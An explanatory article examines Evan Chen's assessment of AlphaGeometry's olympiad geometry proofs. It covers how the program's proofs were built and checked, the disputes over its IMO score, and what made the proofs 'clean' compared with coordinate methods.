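# Evan Chen's assessment of AlphaGeometry's olympiad proofs (January 2024)

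## What Evan Chen was asked to judge, and what Chen said

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems in plane geometry. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, announced it on 17 January 2024. The announcement included a short judgment by Evan Chen, an olympiad coach and textbook author who had read some of the program's proofs. Chen called the output "impressive because it's both verifiable and clean". The quotation also circulated without the sentences that explained it.

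The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959. More than 100 countries now take part, each with a team of up to six. Contestants face six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve three. The subjects are algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry, and usually two of the six problems are geometry. Almost every problem requires a written proof, and a correct answer without one earns almost no points.

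### Geometry problems and their marks

A geometry problem describes a figure and asks for a proof of some further fact about it. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, gives a simple example. A triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. Then BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so all three sides match and the angles at B and C must be equal. Adding something that is not in the problem statement, such as D, is called an auxiliary construction, and on hard problems finding the right one is often most of the work.

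Olympiad problems have the same structure but many more elements. Problem 3 of the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad starts with a triangle, the circle through its corners, and the point where its altitudes meet. Right angles then fix two more points on the circle, and the contestant has to prove that two other circles through points of the figure touch each other.

Each problem is worth 7 marks, for a total of 42. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, a blog post of February 2024, Chen set out the traditional scale: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired, 5 for a small gap away from the centre of the argument, and only 2 for a lot of genuine progress. In practice, a proof earns very little unless it is nearly complete. In the same post, Chen objected to giving partial credit to a geometry student who starts an ugly calculation, gives up five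 pages later and writes that the result follows. IMO markers must write their marking scheme before seeing any student's paper, which Chen has called one of the hardest parts of the job. Officials from each team then argue their students' cases with the markers.

### Chen in January 2024

In *Homepage of Evan Chen*, Chen described himself that spring as a doctoral student in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an olympiad coach. He helped train the United States team and ran his own training programme.

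Chen had won a gold medal for Taiwan at the 2014 IMO, scoring 36 points. He recalls in *Math Contest Photos and History* that one bad result in the 2013 US national olympiad kept him off the American team for two years in a row, so he spent his last year of school flying to Taiwan, where he also held citizenship, to qualify for its team.

Evan Chen had been a grader for the US national olympiad since 2015 and head grader at the US team's summer training camp since 2016, according to his July 2022 curriculum vitae (Chen, 2022). From 2017 he also travelled to the IMO with the American delegation and helped defend its students' papers before the markers. His textbook, *Euclidean Geometry in Mathematical Olympiads* (EGMO), came out in 2016, and according to his page on the book, he wrote it while still in high school. He could therefore judge both whether a proof would earn its marks and whether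 it looked like the geometry he teaches.

### The headline score and the human marking

In *AlphaGeometry*, the DeepMind blog post announcing the system, Trinh and Luong (2024) reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 within the contest's time limit. They reported that the average human gold medallist solved 25.9, and that the best earlier program, which used an algebraic procedure from 1978 called Wu's method, solved 10.

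The human figure needs careful interpretation because it includes partial credit. Trinh and colleagues converted contestants' marks into fractions, so 4 out of 7 counts as 0.57 of a problem, while a program gets either 1 or 0. They described the comparison as approximate. Contestants read the problem in ordinary prose, while AlphaGeometry starts from a translation into a narrow formal language. Mathematicians soon questioned whether several of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions should count as full solutions.

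A computer checked all 25 proofs, but the human marking that the *Nature* paper reports covered only the program's solutions for 2000 and 2015. Trinh and colleagues used a simple template to turn these into English and sent them to "the USA IMO team coach", whom they describe as an experienced olympiad grader who has written books for olympiad geometry training. The coach recommended full marks.

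AlphaGeometry's developers chose the 2000 and 2015 olympiads because the program had solved both geometry problems set in each year. The sample was only four problems, all solved, so Chen's marking doesn't show how well the program does on average. The problems were not easy, though. Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 3 of 2015 are among the three solved problems on which human contestants had scored worst.

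Trieu Trinh, the paper's first author, explained a day after publication why the team had consulted a human expert. Writing in van Doorn's thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024), a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean, Trinh said that any claim expressed in IMO marks or medals needed "extra scrutiny". Trinh also regretted that the press had paid so much attention to the chart comparing the program with people and so little to the table comparing it with other programs, and partly blamed the team for this.

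The coach was almost certainly Chen, but this is an inference, since the *Nature* paper doesn't name the coach. The title of coach alone doesn't settle it. According to ASU+GSV Summit's *Po-Shen Loh*, Loh was national coach of the US team from 2013 to 2023, and Chen assisted in the training. The rest of the description fits Chen closely, apart from the plural "books", as his curriculum vitae lists only one on geometry. The blog post makes the identification convincing, because Trinh and Luong name Chen there as the person who evaluated "a selection of AlphaGeometry's solutions for us". They don't give the size of the selection, which may have been those four proofs or a few more.

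Two geometry problems at 7 marks each would give AlphaGeometry 14 out of 42, with nothing for the other four problems. Trinh and colleagues write that this passes "the medal threshold of 14/42 in the corresponding years", but the threshold was 14 in only one of those years. The International Mathematical Olympiad's official results in *56th IMO 2015* put the bronze cut-off at 14, which AlphaGeometry would have met exactly. Its *41st IMO 2000* puts the cut-off at 11, three marks below AlphaGeometry's score.

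The slip doesn't affect the claim, since 14 points is enough for bronze in both years. But it shows how much depended on the marker in 2015, when losing one mark on either proof would have meant no medal. The bronze cut-off wasn't unusually low that year, although the IMO Register's *UK IMO team leader's report* (2015) notes that the gold cut-off was the lowest since 1981 and takes this as a sign of an exceptionally hard paper.

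Contestants do lose single marks over details. Joseph Myers, who has formalised IMO geometry in Lean, said in van Doorn's thread that students have sometimes lost points for not proving a non-degeneracy condition, an unstated requirement such as two points being distinct. Whether they must prove it depends on the marking scheme for the particular problem, and Myers thought publishing the schemes would be a good idea. "Recommended" is therefore an accurate description of what the coach did, because he gave one experienced grader's opinion, without a marking scheme, a team of markers or an argument with the team's leaders.

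### The statement

Chen's published comment, which Trinh and Luong print in full, is seven sentences long and is about the kind of proof the program produces. It doesn't mention marks or medals; the references to those come from the *Nature* paper.

Chen began by calling AlphaGeometry's output "both verifiable and clean". Earlier AI solutions to proof problems, Chen said, had sometimes been "hit-or-miss", correct only some of the time and in need of a human check. That description may have been mild, since GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, got none of the same 30 problems right when Trinh and colleagues asked it to write full proofs.

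Chen added that AlphaGeometry lacks this weakness because "its solutions have machine-verifiable structure", meaning that a program can check them step by step against stated rules. This remark describes the form of the proofs and doesn't imply that Chen ran such a check. It is also the only part of the comment that a person couldn't confirm just by reading the proofs. A reader of the English version can see whether each line follows from earlier ones, but has to learn from the builders or the code that a machine has gone through the same steps.

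Chen added, "Yet despite this, its output is still human-readable." He had evidently expected proofs suited to a machine to be hard for a person to read. As an example of what he had feared, he described a program that solves geometry problems by brute-force coordinates, with "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation". Chen presented this as something one could have imagined, but similar programs already existed. Wu's method, which had the score of 10, is roughly such a program. It treats a geometry statement as polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points, and Trinh and colleagues note that it decides whether the statement is true without giving a human-readable proof.

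Chen's last claim is that AlphaGeometry uses classical rules about angles and similar triangles "just as students do". Chen never defined "clean", but these last few sentences suggest fairly clearly that a clean proof here is one that a person can follow, that avoids coordinate algebra, and that uses rules an olympiad student already knows. The comparison with students is about those rules, and Chen didn't discuss how the program finds a proof.

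### What the press made of it

Chen's statement was first shortened on DeepMind's own page. Beside the full text, Trinh and Luong display a pull quote that joins Chen's first sentence to the last with an ellipsis. It omits the five sentences in between, which cover the unreliable earlier systems, the machine-verifiable structure and the contrast with coordinates. Without them, "verifiable" is unexplained, and the remark about students seems to account for both adjectives.

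Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* quoted only Chen's phrase "both verifiable and clean". It added that the output resembles what "a human mathematician would write", although Chen had compared it with students' work. The article did say that Chen had evaluated "some" of the output. Data Phoenix kept both "a selection" and Chen's contrast with brute force.

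A 2024 blog post with the same title as the *Nature* paper, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, doesn't mention that Chen was sent only a selection of the proofs. It reports the 25 solved problems and then says that the team "sent the generated proofs to Evan Chen", so anyone who read only the post would suppose that Chen had marked all 25.

The Chen quotations in circulation appear to come from the DeepMind post rather than fresh reporting, so outlets that repeat them are repeating a single opinion. Kahn's *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* (*Fortune*, 2024) doesn't quote Chen. It does report the DeepMind researchers' admission that many of the proofs were less elegant than human ones and generally took many more steps, which bears on Chen's word "clean". For *A.I.'s Latest Challenge* (2024), the New York Times consulted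 the cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. According to IFLScience's *Google's newest AI beats all but the best math olympians*, his point was that the program sees nothing of the figures it reasons about. *MIT Technology Review* also covered the announcement on the day.

The authors also chose Chen themselves and asked for his opinion. In the acknowledgements, Trinh and Luong thank him, among many others, for unspecified "help and support". An independent panel's opinion would have carried more weight. But Chen put his name to the comment, and the solutions are public in the paper's supplement, where other olympiad specialists could check them. Some did so within days. The faults they found with particular problems in van Doorn's thread all concerned contests between 2002 and 2008, and none concerned the four proofs Chen had marked.

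## How AlphaGeometry's proofs were built, and in what sense they were verifiable

AlphaGeometry consists of two programs that alternate. A language model suggests points to add to the figure, and a symbolic deduction engine derives every step that follows. This explains Chen's remark about "machine-verifiable structure". Because the engine does all the deducing, a bad suggestion from the language model usually wastes time without putting an error into the proof. How much assurance verification gives therefore depends on the engine's rules and on the translated problem it starts from.

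### The loop

Trinh translated the contest problems by hand into a small formal language that builds a figure one point at a time. According to *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, about 75% of IMO geometry problems fit this language, which excludes geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry.

A line of the translation gives the engine starting facts and numerical coordinates for the point it introduces, as Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Newclid*, their rebuilt version of the engine. If the line introduces d as the incentre of a triangle, the point where the bisectors of its three angles meet, the starting facts are that certain angles at the corners are equal. The coordinates ensure that the program always has a concrete drawing of the figure.

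The engine then derives every fact it can. One part, the deductive database (DD), applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other, algebraic reasoning (AR), does linear algebra on angles, ratios and distances. Each works on the other's results until neither produces anything new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. If the goal has not been derived by then, the language model is given the problem and the constructions so far and proposes another construction, and the engine runs again on the enlarged figure.

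In the isosceles triangle described earlier, the engine starts with AB = AC and stops when it runs out of deductions. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC, which gives the engine the two new facts the proof needs. BD = DC makes triangles ABD and ACD congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

Hard problems need more searching. The program keeps up to 512 sequences of constructions at once and extends them for at most 16 rounds. Once it has a proof, it reruns the engine without each combination of the added points and removes any points the proof doesn't need. The proof for Problem 3 of 2015, one of the four that Chen marked, has three added points.

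### Chasing angles with a matrix

Olympiad proofs involve a lot of simple arithmetic with angles, and geometric rules alone cover little of it. AR turns this arithmetic into linear equations. It gives each line a direction, measured from a fixed axis, so that an angle is the difference between two directions. It takes logarithms of ratios, so that AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Every such equality has the form a − b = c − d and fills one row of a matrix. Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them, then finds other equalities that follow from those in the matrix.

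Trinh and colleagues give a small example with three equations:

- a − b = b − c
- d − c = a − d
- b − c = c − e

Elimination gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e, b = d and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. The new fact is b = d, which is easy to confirm by hand because the first equation puts b halfway between a and c, and the second puts d there too. The third equation isn't needed to show this.

The example involves an unstated division by 2. The first two equations together give 2b = 2d, which implies b = d for lengths but not for directions. AR counts directions modulo 180 degrees, because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. If a, b, c and e are 0 and d is 90 degrees, all three equations hold, yet b and d differ by a right angle. Mirek Olšák, whose program GeoLogic supplied the elimination method that AlphaGeometry extends, made the general point in van Doorn's thread that division is not allowed in angle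 chasing, unlike in ordinary elimination. A check against the drawing would catch a false equality of this kind, but the justification for the step would then be the drawing rather than the algebra.

### A hundred million invented theorems

The language model learned to propose constructions without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and ran the engine on them, using 100,000 processors for 72 hours. For each fact the engine derived, a procedure called traceback worked backwards to find a minimal set of premises and steps that led to it. The premises and the fact make up a problem, and the steps are its solution.

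The same procedure produces auxiliary constructions, such as extra points that a solver adds to a figure to prove a result. In one of the paper's examples, the engine derives that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. Traceback shows that the proof uses two points, D and E, which are not needed to draw either line. The procedure therefore moves D and E from the problem to the solution, as auxiliary points.

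After removing duplicates, the team had about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million contained at least one auxiliary construction. They trained a small model, with 151 million parameters, on all of them and then again on the 9 million. They found none of the 30 test problems in the training data. A version trained on a fifth of the examples still solved 21 of the problems.

### The "hit-or-miss" systems

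GPT-4 is the paper's example of the unreliable kind of system Chen described. It scored zero, even with several rounds to reflect and revise. Trinh and colleagues report that it often made errors of grammar and meaning and showed little understanding of the problem statements. It may even have had an unfair advantage, because its training data could have included published solutions.

They also tried replacing AlphaGeometry's language model with GPT-4, which proposed constructions while the engine did the deducing. This combination solved 15 problems, though the engine could solve most of those by itself. GPT-4's mistakes no longer ended up in the proofs, which supports Chen's explanation of why AlphaGeometry was more reliable. However, GPT-4's score of zero when working alone reflects the models of the time. By 2026, general-purpose language models were writing geometry proofs that passed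 much stricter checks than AlphaGeometry's.

### What the translation leaves out

The engine proves the translated statement, which is sometimes weaker than the contest problem. Joseph Myers gave an example in van Doorn's thread the day after the announcement. Problem 2 of 2002 asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, given that one angle is less than 120 degrees. Without that condition, the point could be an excentre, where the bisectors of two exterior angles meet. Myers wrote that contestants who didn't use the condition got at most 6 of the 7 points, and that he found it in neither the translation nor the machine's proof.

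Trinh replied about two hours later and in effect agreed. The engine's rules cannot express inequalities, so the translated problem requires only a proof that the point is an incentre or an excentre. The benchmark also includes this problem twice, once for each of two bisectors. Myers had noticed that the paper's supplement printed garbled versions of both, and Trinh attributed this to an error in generating the document.

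For Problem 1 of 2004, the program proved more than the contest asked in one respect and less in another. In an acute triangle ABC, the circle with diameter BC cuts AB at M and AC at N, and O is the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The task is to prove that the circle through B, M and R and the circle through C, N and R share a point P on side BC.

Traceback showed that the proof never used the fact that O is the midpoint of BC, so the program had found a more general theorem. The result requires only that O be equally far from M and N. The bisector of angle MON is then the perpendicular bisector of MN, which puts R on the circle through A, M and N (provided AM and AN differ), and the rest follows by angle chasing. But the translated theorem establishes only that P lies on the line BC. The contest problem requires P to lie between B and C, and Trinh and colleagues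 acknowledge that neither the general theorem nor its proof guarantees this.

Heather Macbeth went through the whole list in van Doorn's thread and put the score nearer 21 of 32 than 25 of 30. Macbeth objected to four of the solved problems:

| Problem | What the translation changed |
|---|---|
| 2003, Problem 4 | dropped one direction of an "if and only if" |
| 2004, Problem 5 | dropped one direction of an "if and only if" |
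| 2005, Problem 5 | told the program which point to use, where contestants had to find it |
| 2008, Problem 1 | counted one of two parts as a full solution |

Macbeth also named five problems that seemed to fit the language but were missing from the test. Adding all five would make 35 problems, but Macbeth counted 32 without showing how. The benchmark splits at least two contest problems in half, which probably explains part of the difference. The recount is best treated as a rough estimate. Macbeth still called the result impressive and thought the program would generally solve the easier geometry problems at an IMO.

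For the claims about IMO marks, Trinh pointed to the human grading, which covered only 2000 and 2015. Trinh said that all the other comparisons in the paper are between programs, which receive the same translated statements and either succeed or fail. This is a good defence of the ranking of programs, but it helps less with the comparison to gold medallists, who had to solve the problems in full.

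### What the engine takes from the drawing

The other objections concern the proofs. Trinh and colleagues write that in this kind of system each proof step is "logically and numerically verified", meaning that it follows from a rule or from the linear algebra and that it holds in the drawing. Sicca and colleagues found that some of the rules are hard-coded in the program and missing from its published rule file, and that in rare cases the engine takes a fact straight from the drawing. For instance, incentres and excentres have equivalent symbolic definitions, so the engine can distinguish them only by their coordinates.

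Julien Narboux, a specialist in machine-checked geometry, singled out a rule from the file in van Doorn's thread. The rule concludes that EF is parallel to BC if E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC. B and C must be different points, since otherwise E and F coincide too and neither line is defined. Narboux was willing to assume that the points in the problem statement are in general position. But he argued that a proof has to establish such conditions for points added later, which can require splitting it into cases. He asked Trinh whether the program dealt with this and got no answer in the thread.

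Myers had the same question. Most of the work in his own Lean proof of an IMO geometry problem had gone into non-degeneracy conditions, and he could see none among the intermediate steps of AlphaGeometry's proofs. Human contestants can often skip these conditions because they are obvious. They could not do so on Problem 6 of the 2023 IMO, where one such condition was that six points do not all lie on one circle.

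Olšák explained that AlphaGeometry does without them by relying on the numerical drawing for questions of position, as his own GeoLogic does, so its proofs do not carry over directly into formal mathematics. In the forum thread *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025), Myers quoted an extreme case from the Newclid team, which found that the correctness of AlphaGeometry's published proof for Problem 2 of 2009 depends on a choice the software makes at random. The theorem is still true, but the proof may not cover every figure that fits the problem.

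Chen's full marks are good evidence that four proofs, as written out in English, had no gap that an experienced grader would penalise. Graders overlook missing conditions when these are obvious, so a proof can earn 7 points and still fail a formal check. The marks don't show whether the engine's rules are sound in general, or whether the other 21 solved problems were translated faithfully. For those 21 problems, "verifiable" means that a program checked the steps against its own rules and its own drawing.

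### Proofs that Lean accepts

Lean proofs are verified to a higher standard. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, a Lean proof encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion, and a core program called the kernel checks it. No drawing is involved. But gaps in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, made many olympiad geometry questions impractical even to state, so when DeepMind tried its Lean-based prover on the 2024 IMO problems, it used a successor of AlphaGeometry for the geometry.

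In July 2025 a contributor to the thread *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation*, who was trying to translate Newclid's proofs into Lean, accused AlphaGeometry of using false rules. One of these rules says that if points A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle between the lines PA and PB equals the angle between QA and QB. This is a correct theorem for angles between lines, counted modulo 180 degrees, though it can fail for ordinary angles because the two may add up to 180 degrees instead. Two days later the contributor admitted misreading the notation but still objected to using a drawing to settle orientation. Tang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Euclean*, still list the rule as incorrect, citing this thread, but their complaints about the drawing and about non-degeneracy conditions are valid.

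*Euclean* translates geometry problems into Lean and writes out their hidden conditions. For example, it states that a triangle's corners are not on one line, and that A and B differ when a problem mentions line AB. Human annotators checked its first attempts at 180 of the harder problems and judged 49% faithful. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanGeo*, instead built a Lean library and benchmark for competition geometry, partly because AlphaGeometry's closed language cannot handle inequalities.

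*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Its system uses general-purpose language models to translate problems into Lean and then prove or refute the translations. Of 43 past IMO geometry problems, it proved 29 as translated and found counterexamples to the other 14, mostly because the translated statements lacked a condition about degenerate cases or the order of points. After experts repaired those 14 statements, the system proved them all.

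One of the 14 was Problem 2 of 2007, which is also among the five that Macbeth found missing from AlphaGeometry's test. The problem begins with a parallelogram ABCD. The translation omitted the condition that A, B and C are not on one line, and the system found a figure, with B and C at the same point, in which every stated condition holds but the conclusion is false.

Experts miss such cases too. Shen and colleagues had three experts judge 200 translated statements. The experts accepted 157 as faithful, but the system then refuted 22 of them. That error rate does not transfer to Chen, who was marking proofs rather than checking statements, but it shows how easily a trained reader fills in a missing condition.

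MechGeo finds its own proofs rather than converting AlphaGeometry's, and it relies heavily on algebra. In one test with a weaker language model, removing the external algebra software cut the number of proofs from 73 to 29, out of 231 problems. Much of that algebra is calculation with coordinates, which Chen was pleased not to find in AlphaGeometry's solutions.

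## What made the proofs clean to an author of a geometry textbook

When Chen called AlphaGeometry's output "clean", he was contrasting two ways of proving a geometry theorem. In a classical proof, the solver reasons about the figure, using equal angles, similar triangles and circles. In a coordinate proof, the solver gives each point a pair of numbers, turns the conditions into equations and proves the claim with algebra.

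### One theorem, two proofs

A short example is the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half. Let ABCD be a parallelogram whose diagonals AC and BD meet at X.

The classical proof uses two triangles, XAB and XCD. AB and CD are parallel, so angle XAB equals angle XCD, and angle XBA equals angle XDC. AB and CD also have the same length, so the triangles are congruent, which gives XA = XC and XB = XD.

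For the coordinate proof, put A at (0, 0), B at (u, 0) and C at (v, w), which forces D to be (v − u, w). Call the crossing point (x, y). It lies on both diagonals, so:

- wx − vy = 0 (X is on AC)
- w(x − u) − (v − 2u)y = 0 (X is on BD)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u(w − 2y) = 0, so y = w/2 and then x = v/2, the coordinates of the midpoint of both diagonals.

Both proofs are correct and fairly short. The classical one shows that the result holds because the diagonals cut off two copies of the same triangle. The algebraic one doesn't need an idea like this, so it is easier to automate but less interesting to read.

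### Wu's method

Wu's method turns coordinate proofs into a fixed procedure. A program writes the hypotheses as polynomials and combines them until each one introduces a single new unknown. For the parallelogram these are u(2y − w) = 0, which involves only y, and wx − vy = 0, which adds x. The program then divides the claim by these polynomials, removing one unknown at a time, and the theorem follows if nothing is left over. For the claim 2x − v = 0, the result is:

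uw(2x − v) = 2u(wx − vy) + v · u(2y − w)

Both terms on the right are zero by hypothesis, so the left side is zero too. If neither u nor w is zero, then 2x = v. If either is zero, the parallelogram has collapsed onto a line, so the method also produces the non-degeneracy conditions. AlphaGeometry's engine relied on a drawing for these.

Anyone can check the polynomial identity by multiplying it out, but it contains no angles or triangles. The polynomials can also be enormous for an olympiad figure with a dozen points. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran the method on a laptop, where it either solved a problem almost immediately or ran out of memory within five minutes.

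They also found that Wu's method performed better than the *Nature* paper had reported. It solved 15 of the 30 IMO problems instead of 10, although their software couldn't express four of the 30. Fourteen solutions took under five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, solved 21 problems between them. Two of the 15 that Wu's method solved alone were problems AlphaGeometry had missed, so Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, more than the average gold medallist.

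Sinha and colleagues argued against dismissing algebra just because people can't read its proofs. This is a fair objection to ranking provers by style, but it doesn't undermine Chen's contrast, since he was comparing what the proofs are like to read. The two extra problems also didn't necessarily call for algebra. One was half of Problem 1 of 2008, and Chen's *Auto-Generated EGMO Solutions Treasury* (2025) has two short classical solutions to the whole problem. The second solution, credited to Ritwin Narra, shows that the centre of the triangle's circumcircle is equally far from all six points that must be shown to lie on a circle.

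### What the textbook teaches

Chen accepted computation in geometry and taught it in his textbook, *Euclidean Geometry in Mathematical Olympiads* (2016). The contents list on the American Mathematical Society's page for the book starts with angle chasing, circles, and lengths and ratios, the tools he recognised in AlphaGeometry's output. The second part covers trigonometric and Cartesian calculation, complex numbers, and barycentric coordinates, which describe a point by weights on the three corners of a triangle. The third part covers more advanced methods such as inversion and projective geometry. The chapter on barycentric coordinates grew out of a 2012 handout that Chen describes on his *Olympiad Articles* page as one of his most famous.

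In *Some Advice for Olympiad Geometry* (2016), Chen said he balanced classical techniques and computation about evenly. He described computation as "straightforward and reliable, albeit tedious and time-consuming". He used "tedious" again in 2024 to describe the brute-force program he had imagined.

An experienced solver can write a coordinate proof quickly. Problem 4 of 2014 defines two lines, BM and CN, and asks for a proof that they meet on the circle through A, B and C. One of Chen's three solutions finds that the lines meet at the point with weights −a² : 2b² : 2c², where a, b and c are the triangle's side lengths. The circle's equation is a²yz + b²zx + c²xy = 0. Substituting the weights gives 4a²b²c² − 2a²b²c² − 2a²b²c², which is zero, so the point lies on the circle. The solution takes only a few lines, so Chen probably dreaded long calculations rather than algebra itself.

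### Angles without a picture

The textbook and the engine also measure angles in the same way. Ordinary angle chasing can depend on the picture, because moving a point to the other side of a line may turn an angle into its supplement. The usual remedy, described in Art of Problem Solving's *Directed angles*, is to measure the anticlockwise turn from one line to another and ignore multiples of 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry's engine computes the same quantity by subtracting line directions modulo 180 degrees.

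Chen typically uses directed angles "without further comment", as he says in his solutions to a 2015 contest, *EGMO 2015 Solution Notes* (2024). He also knows how easily a proof can depend on its diagram. According to the errata on his page for *Euclidean Geometry in Mathematical Olympiads*, the proof of Theorem 1.3 assumes that a certain point lies inside the triangle. Another correction there fills a gap with a chain of six equal directed angles.

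AlphaGeometry's angle chasing is similar but more laborious. The code's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes the end of a proof for Problem 1 of 2000, one of the four problems Chen marked. The goal is EP = EQ. The program cites two earlier facts, numbered 46 and 55, which amount to these equations if each pair of letters stands for the direction of a line:

- BE − QE = EA − QP
- QP − BE = EP − EA

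Adding them gives QP − QE = EP − QP, so triangle EPQ has equal angles at Q and P. The next line gives EP = EQ. A student would recognise both steps, although the program doesn't write out the addition.

### Building a figure and hiding points

Chen also composes olympiad problems, and his method resembles the way AlphaGeometry's developers made their training data. He summarised it in *Writing Olympiad Geometry Problems* (2015) as "build up, then tear down". He starts with a familiar figure, adds points until something unexpected seems to be true, and works out why. Then he erases every point that the statement doesn't need.

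One of Chen's examples became a problem in the selection test for the 2015 US team. He drew a triangle with its inscribed circle and added another circle. He noticed that a line from a corner of the triangle seemed to meet the new circle at a point on a line already in the figure. Proving this took over half an hour and required another point, N, the midpoint of a side. He then removed N, two more points and the added circle from the statement, so contestants had to find for themselves any of these they needed.

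The traceback procedure described earlier moves auxiliary points out of the problem and into the solution, much as a problem setter does. AlphaGeometry learned to put such points back, which may partly explain why its added points made sense to Chen.

Chen and AlphaGeometry built up problems differently. In *Writing Olympiad Geometry* (2014), another post as vEnhance, Chen described trying to find problems by drawing at random. Two hours of this produced nothing, but starting from a figure that already had some structure worked on all four attempts. AlphaGeometry's developers, Trinh and colleagues, started from random figures on a far larger scale. They also let the generator add ready-made objects such as centroids and excentres, which they credit with helping it rediscover known theorems. Most of the theorems it found lacked the symmetry that people tend to look for, whereas Chen keeps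 the version of a result that is "most elegant (or hardest)".

TongGeometry, a later program that both proposes and solves problems, is closer to Chen's approach. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) says that its developers used existing problem diagrams to guide data generation. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems on AlphaGeometry's test, and contest committees have chosen some of the problems it proposed. A committee has to find a problem attractive as well as correct, so these choices are evidence about taste that AlphaGeometry's score couldn't provide.

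### Problem 3 of 2015, by Chen and by AlphaGeometry

Problem 3 of 2015, which both Chen and AlphaGeometry solved, is the clearest test of "clean". In it, ABC is an acute triangle with AB longer than AC. H is the point where its altitudes meet, F is the foot of the altitude from A, and M is the midpoint of BC. Q and K lie on the circle through A, B and C, and the angles HQA and HKQ are right angles. The task is to prove that the circles KQH and FKM are tangent.

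Chen's solution uses inversion, a transformation that moves each point along its line through a fixed centre, so that near points go far away and far points come near. Circles through the centre become straight lines, other circles stay circles, and curves that touch still touch afterwards. Chen inverts about H, sending each point to the opposite side of H, and chooses the scale so that F goes to A, M goes to Q and K goes to a new point L. The circle KQH passes through H, so it becomes the line LM. The circle FKM becomes the circle through A, L and Q. It remains to prove that the line touches this circle, and Chen does so with two claims:

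1. LM is parallel to AQ, because both are perpendicular to the line through M, H and Q.
2. LA = LQ, because L lies on the perpendicular bisector of AQ. Chen proves this with a rectangle whose corners are L, M and the midpoints of AH and HQ.

The proof ends with the fact that when a triangle has two equal sides, the line through their common corner parallel to the third side is tangent to the triangle's circumcircle. The whole proof fills less than a page, though a reader has to know inversion and the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of a triangle's sides, the feet of its altitudes and the midpoints between its corners and H, the point where the altitudes meet.

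AlphaGeometry's proof has 109 logical steps, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2024). It adds the midpoints of BH, CH and MK. The first two lie on a circle with M and the midpoint of HQ, which is the centre of circle KQH. After a long angle chase, the program shows that the centres of the two circles in the problem lie on a line with K, which is on both circles, so the circles are tangent at K.

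The circle through those four points is the nine-point circle, so both proofs rely on it. Chen names the circle and uses the known fact that inversion about H can swap it with the triangle's circumcircle. The program derives only the equal angles it needs, without singling out the circle as notable.

AlphaGeometry's proof is longer than Chen's partly because it lists small deductions that he leaves out, and his solution would also grow if he had to justify inversion from basic rules. Even so, 109 steps is long for the program. Trinh and colleagues describe 200-step proofs as four times the average length for olympiad theorems, which implies an average of about 50 steps. They also found that, of the problems AlphaGeometry solved, the three hardest for contestants needed exceptionally long proofs. Chen marked two of these, so the output he called clean included long proofs.

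### Readable and illuminating

A student who has read the first part of Chen's book could check AlphaGeometry's proof line by line, but might be unable to follow Chen's own proof. Chen's proof is much more illuminating, because a student who follows it learns an inversion that works on other problems and can explain why the circles touch.

Chen draws a similar distinction in his own notes. For a problem from the 2010 US olympiad, he gives a "bare-hands" angle chase and then a second solution that "requires more insight but makes it clearer what is going on". The second solution also shows that one of the problem's conditions is unnecessary. AlphaGeometry found an unnecessary condition in Problem 1 of 2004 through traceback, not through a more revealing argument.

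In his 2016 advice, Chen wrote that the main difficulty of a hard problem is often finding a crucial intermediate claim, after which each part may be no harder than an easy problem. The two claims stand out in his solution to Problem 3, but AlphaGeometry's numbered steps all look alike, so the reader has to work out which ones matter.

Trinh and colleagues write that AlphaGeometry works with "a much lower-level toolkit for proving than humans do" and that this limits how readable its proofs are. The version of the 2015 proof in the paper's main figure is "greatly shortened and edited", with the full version in the supplement, so people who saw only the figure would have had too favorable an impression of the program's style. Later developers also worked on readability, and Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* advertises clearer proofs than the previous version of Newclid produced.

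Chen's comparison with students also depends on which students he meant. In a note on an older problem, he recalls that cross ratios, a tool of projective geometry, were an advanced technique at the US training camp in 2010, but that now "even the middle schoolers" seem to know them. AlphaGeometry uses rules that students learn early, and a well-trained contestant would know many shortcuts that the program lacks.

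### AlphaGeometry2 and its strange points

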